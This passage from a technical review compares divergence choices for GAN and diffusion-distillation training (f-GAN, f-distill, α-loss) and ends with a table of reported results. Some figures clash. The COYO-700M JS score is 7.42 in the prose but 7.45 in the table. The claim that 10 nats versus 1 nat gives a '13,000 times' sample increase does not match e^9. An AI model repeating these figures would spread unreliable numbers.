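| Reverse KL | 2.13 | 1.27 | 8.17 |

Forward KL scores best on CIFAR-10 and worst on COYO-700M, where its loss also fluctuated much more than that of JS. The 0.08 difference on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, since the scores of good models on that data set can vary by several hundredths between seeds. The gap of 1.25 on COYO-700M is 17% of the JS score (7.42 in the paper's main results) and much harder to dismiss as chance, though Xu and colleagues report only one result per setting.

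They had already tried to control the weights by dividing the estimated ratios by their average, because the true average is 1, and then dividing the weights by their average within each batch. For the text-to-image models, they also started from a model trained with reverse KL, because the discriminator's early estimates were inaccurate. The two normalisations made the forward-KL loss much steadier on ImageNet, but they weren't enough on COYO-700M.

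Xu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate density ratios contributed to the problem on COYO-700M, but they didn't test this. Forward KL would have highly variable weights even with exact ratios if the distributions were far enough apart. There may also be a bias that better discriminator training wouldn't remove. The method needs the ratio between the diffusion model's density and the generator's, but the discriminator compares real images with generated ones. If the diffusion model's images differ from those in COYO-700M, even an ideal discriminator gives the wrong weights.

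Another failure reported in the same paper probably has nothing to do with density ratios. Training diverged with both JS and reverse KL when Xu and colleagues strongly increased *guidance*, a setting that makes images follow their captions more closely. Removing the GAN loss didn't help, and without that loss reverse KL doesn't need a discriminator, because it gives every sample the same weight. In preliminary experiments, limiting the size of the diffusion model's own output prevented the divergence.

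On CIFAR-10, f-distill reached an FID of 1.99 with squared Hellinger and 2.05 with Jeffreys, both close to its result with JS. In f-GAN, these divergences also determined the discriminator's loss, while in f-distill they don't. The discriminator losses may therefore have caused the failures on MNIST in 2016. But f-distill also starts from a trained diffusion model and gets its main gradient from two other networks, and either difference could have made training more stable.

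### Limiting the discriminator's slope

JS remains a common choice for stability. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, from March 2026, uses it instead of KL for experiments on discrete data because JS is symmetric and stays finite even when the two distributions only partly overlap.

The paper mainly studies data with a known dependency structure, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. It replaces a single discriminator for all the variables with a small one for each variable and its direct influences, and reports more stable training as a result. Comparing fewer variables at a time should also make density ratios easier to estimate. If ten independent variables each contribute 1 nat to the forward KL, the divergence for a single discriminator is 10 nats. By the exponential bound, the minimum number of generated samples is then about 13,000 times as high as at 1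 nat.

The theory also covers *interpolative divergences*, which restrict the functions the discriminator may use. For forward KL, the restricted version is

$$\sup_{V\in\Gamma}\Big\{\mathbb E_{p^*}[V(x)]-\ln\mathbb E_{p_\theta}\big[e^{V(x)}\big]\Big\},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of allowed functions. If $\Gamma$ contains every bounded function, this is ordinary forward KL. A common restriction allows only functions whose slope never exceeds a limit $L$, which gives a divergence between KL and the Wasserstein distance.

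Suppose all the data lie at one point and all generated samples at another, a distance $t$ away. Forward KL is infinite and JS is $\ln2$ for every $t>0$, so neither gives the generator a useful gradient. The restricted divergence is $Lt$, which falls steadily as the generated samples approach the data.

The limit also makes the estimate less noisy, but it lowers the divergence being estimated. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 4 apart, the ideal log ratio has a slope of 4. If $L=1$, the best allowed function has a slope of 1, and the divergence falls from 8 to 3.5. With 1,000 generated samples, the standard deviation of the average of $e^V$, divided by its true mean, falls from 94 to 0.04.

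Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties also restrict the discriminator's slope in practice. When they stabilise a GAN, they could be reducing noise, keeping the gradient from vanishing or, if the penalty pulls the slope towards zero, damping rotation.

### Comparing the reports

The table lists the main comparisons on data, with the baseline first where there is one. "NS" marks the non-saturating loss.

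| Variant | Task | Runs per setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-GAN, eight objectives | MNIST | Several, number not given | Difference between repetitions | Up to 50 nats |
| f-GAN, three objectives | LSUN | 1 reported | Appearance of samples | Equally realistic |
| α-loss, $\alpha_D$ from 1 to 0.5 | Ring | 200 | Total failure | 30% to 5% |
| α-loss (NS), best setting | Ring | 200 | All clusters covered | 22% to 45% |
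| α-loss (NS), $\alpha_D$ from 1 to 0.7 | CelebA, rate 0.0006 | About 50 | FID below 80 | 59.5% to 91.5% |
| α-loss (NS), $\alpha_D$ from 1 to 0.6 | LSUN, rate 0.0002 | About 50 | FID below 800 | 36.2% to 90.4% |
| f-distill, JS and forward KL | CIFAR-10 | 1 reported | FID | 2.00 and 1.92 |
| f-distill, JS and forward KL | ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1 reported | FID | 1.16 and 1.21 |
| f-distill, JS and forward KL | COYO-700M | 1 reported | FID and loss fluctuation | 7.45 and 8.70; forward KL fluctuates more |

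The reported results are most consistent on easy problems, where the choice of divergence makes little difference to whether training works. Examples are the f-GAN mixture experiment, the α-loss GANs at low learning rates and f-distill on CIFAR-10. Forward KL's trouble on COYO-700M also fits the theory of exponential weights and forward KL's failures in the simulations by Shen and colleagues.

Reports on squared Hellinger conflict the most. It apparently failed on MNIST, but it produced realistic images of classrooms and did well in f-distill. As a discriminator loss, it made the ring experiment much more reliable. These studies used it in different parts of training, with different optimisers and networks, so knowing that a GAN uses squared Hellinger isn't enough to predict how stable it will be.

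Four of the nine comparisons have only one reported result per setting, as does Shen and colleagues' comparison of AGE with an f-GAN on CelebA. The four comparisons with about 50 or more runs all come from Welfert and colleagues, and none of them varies $\alpha_D$ without also changing the generator's weights.
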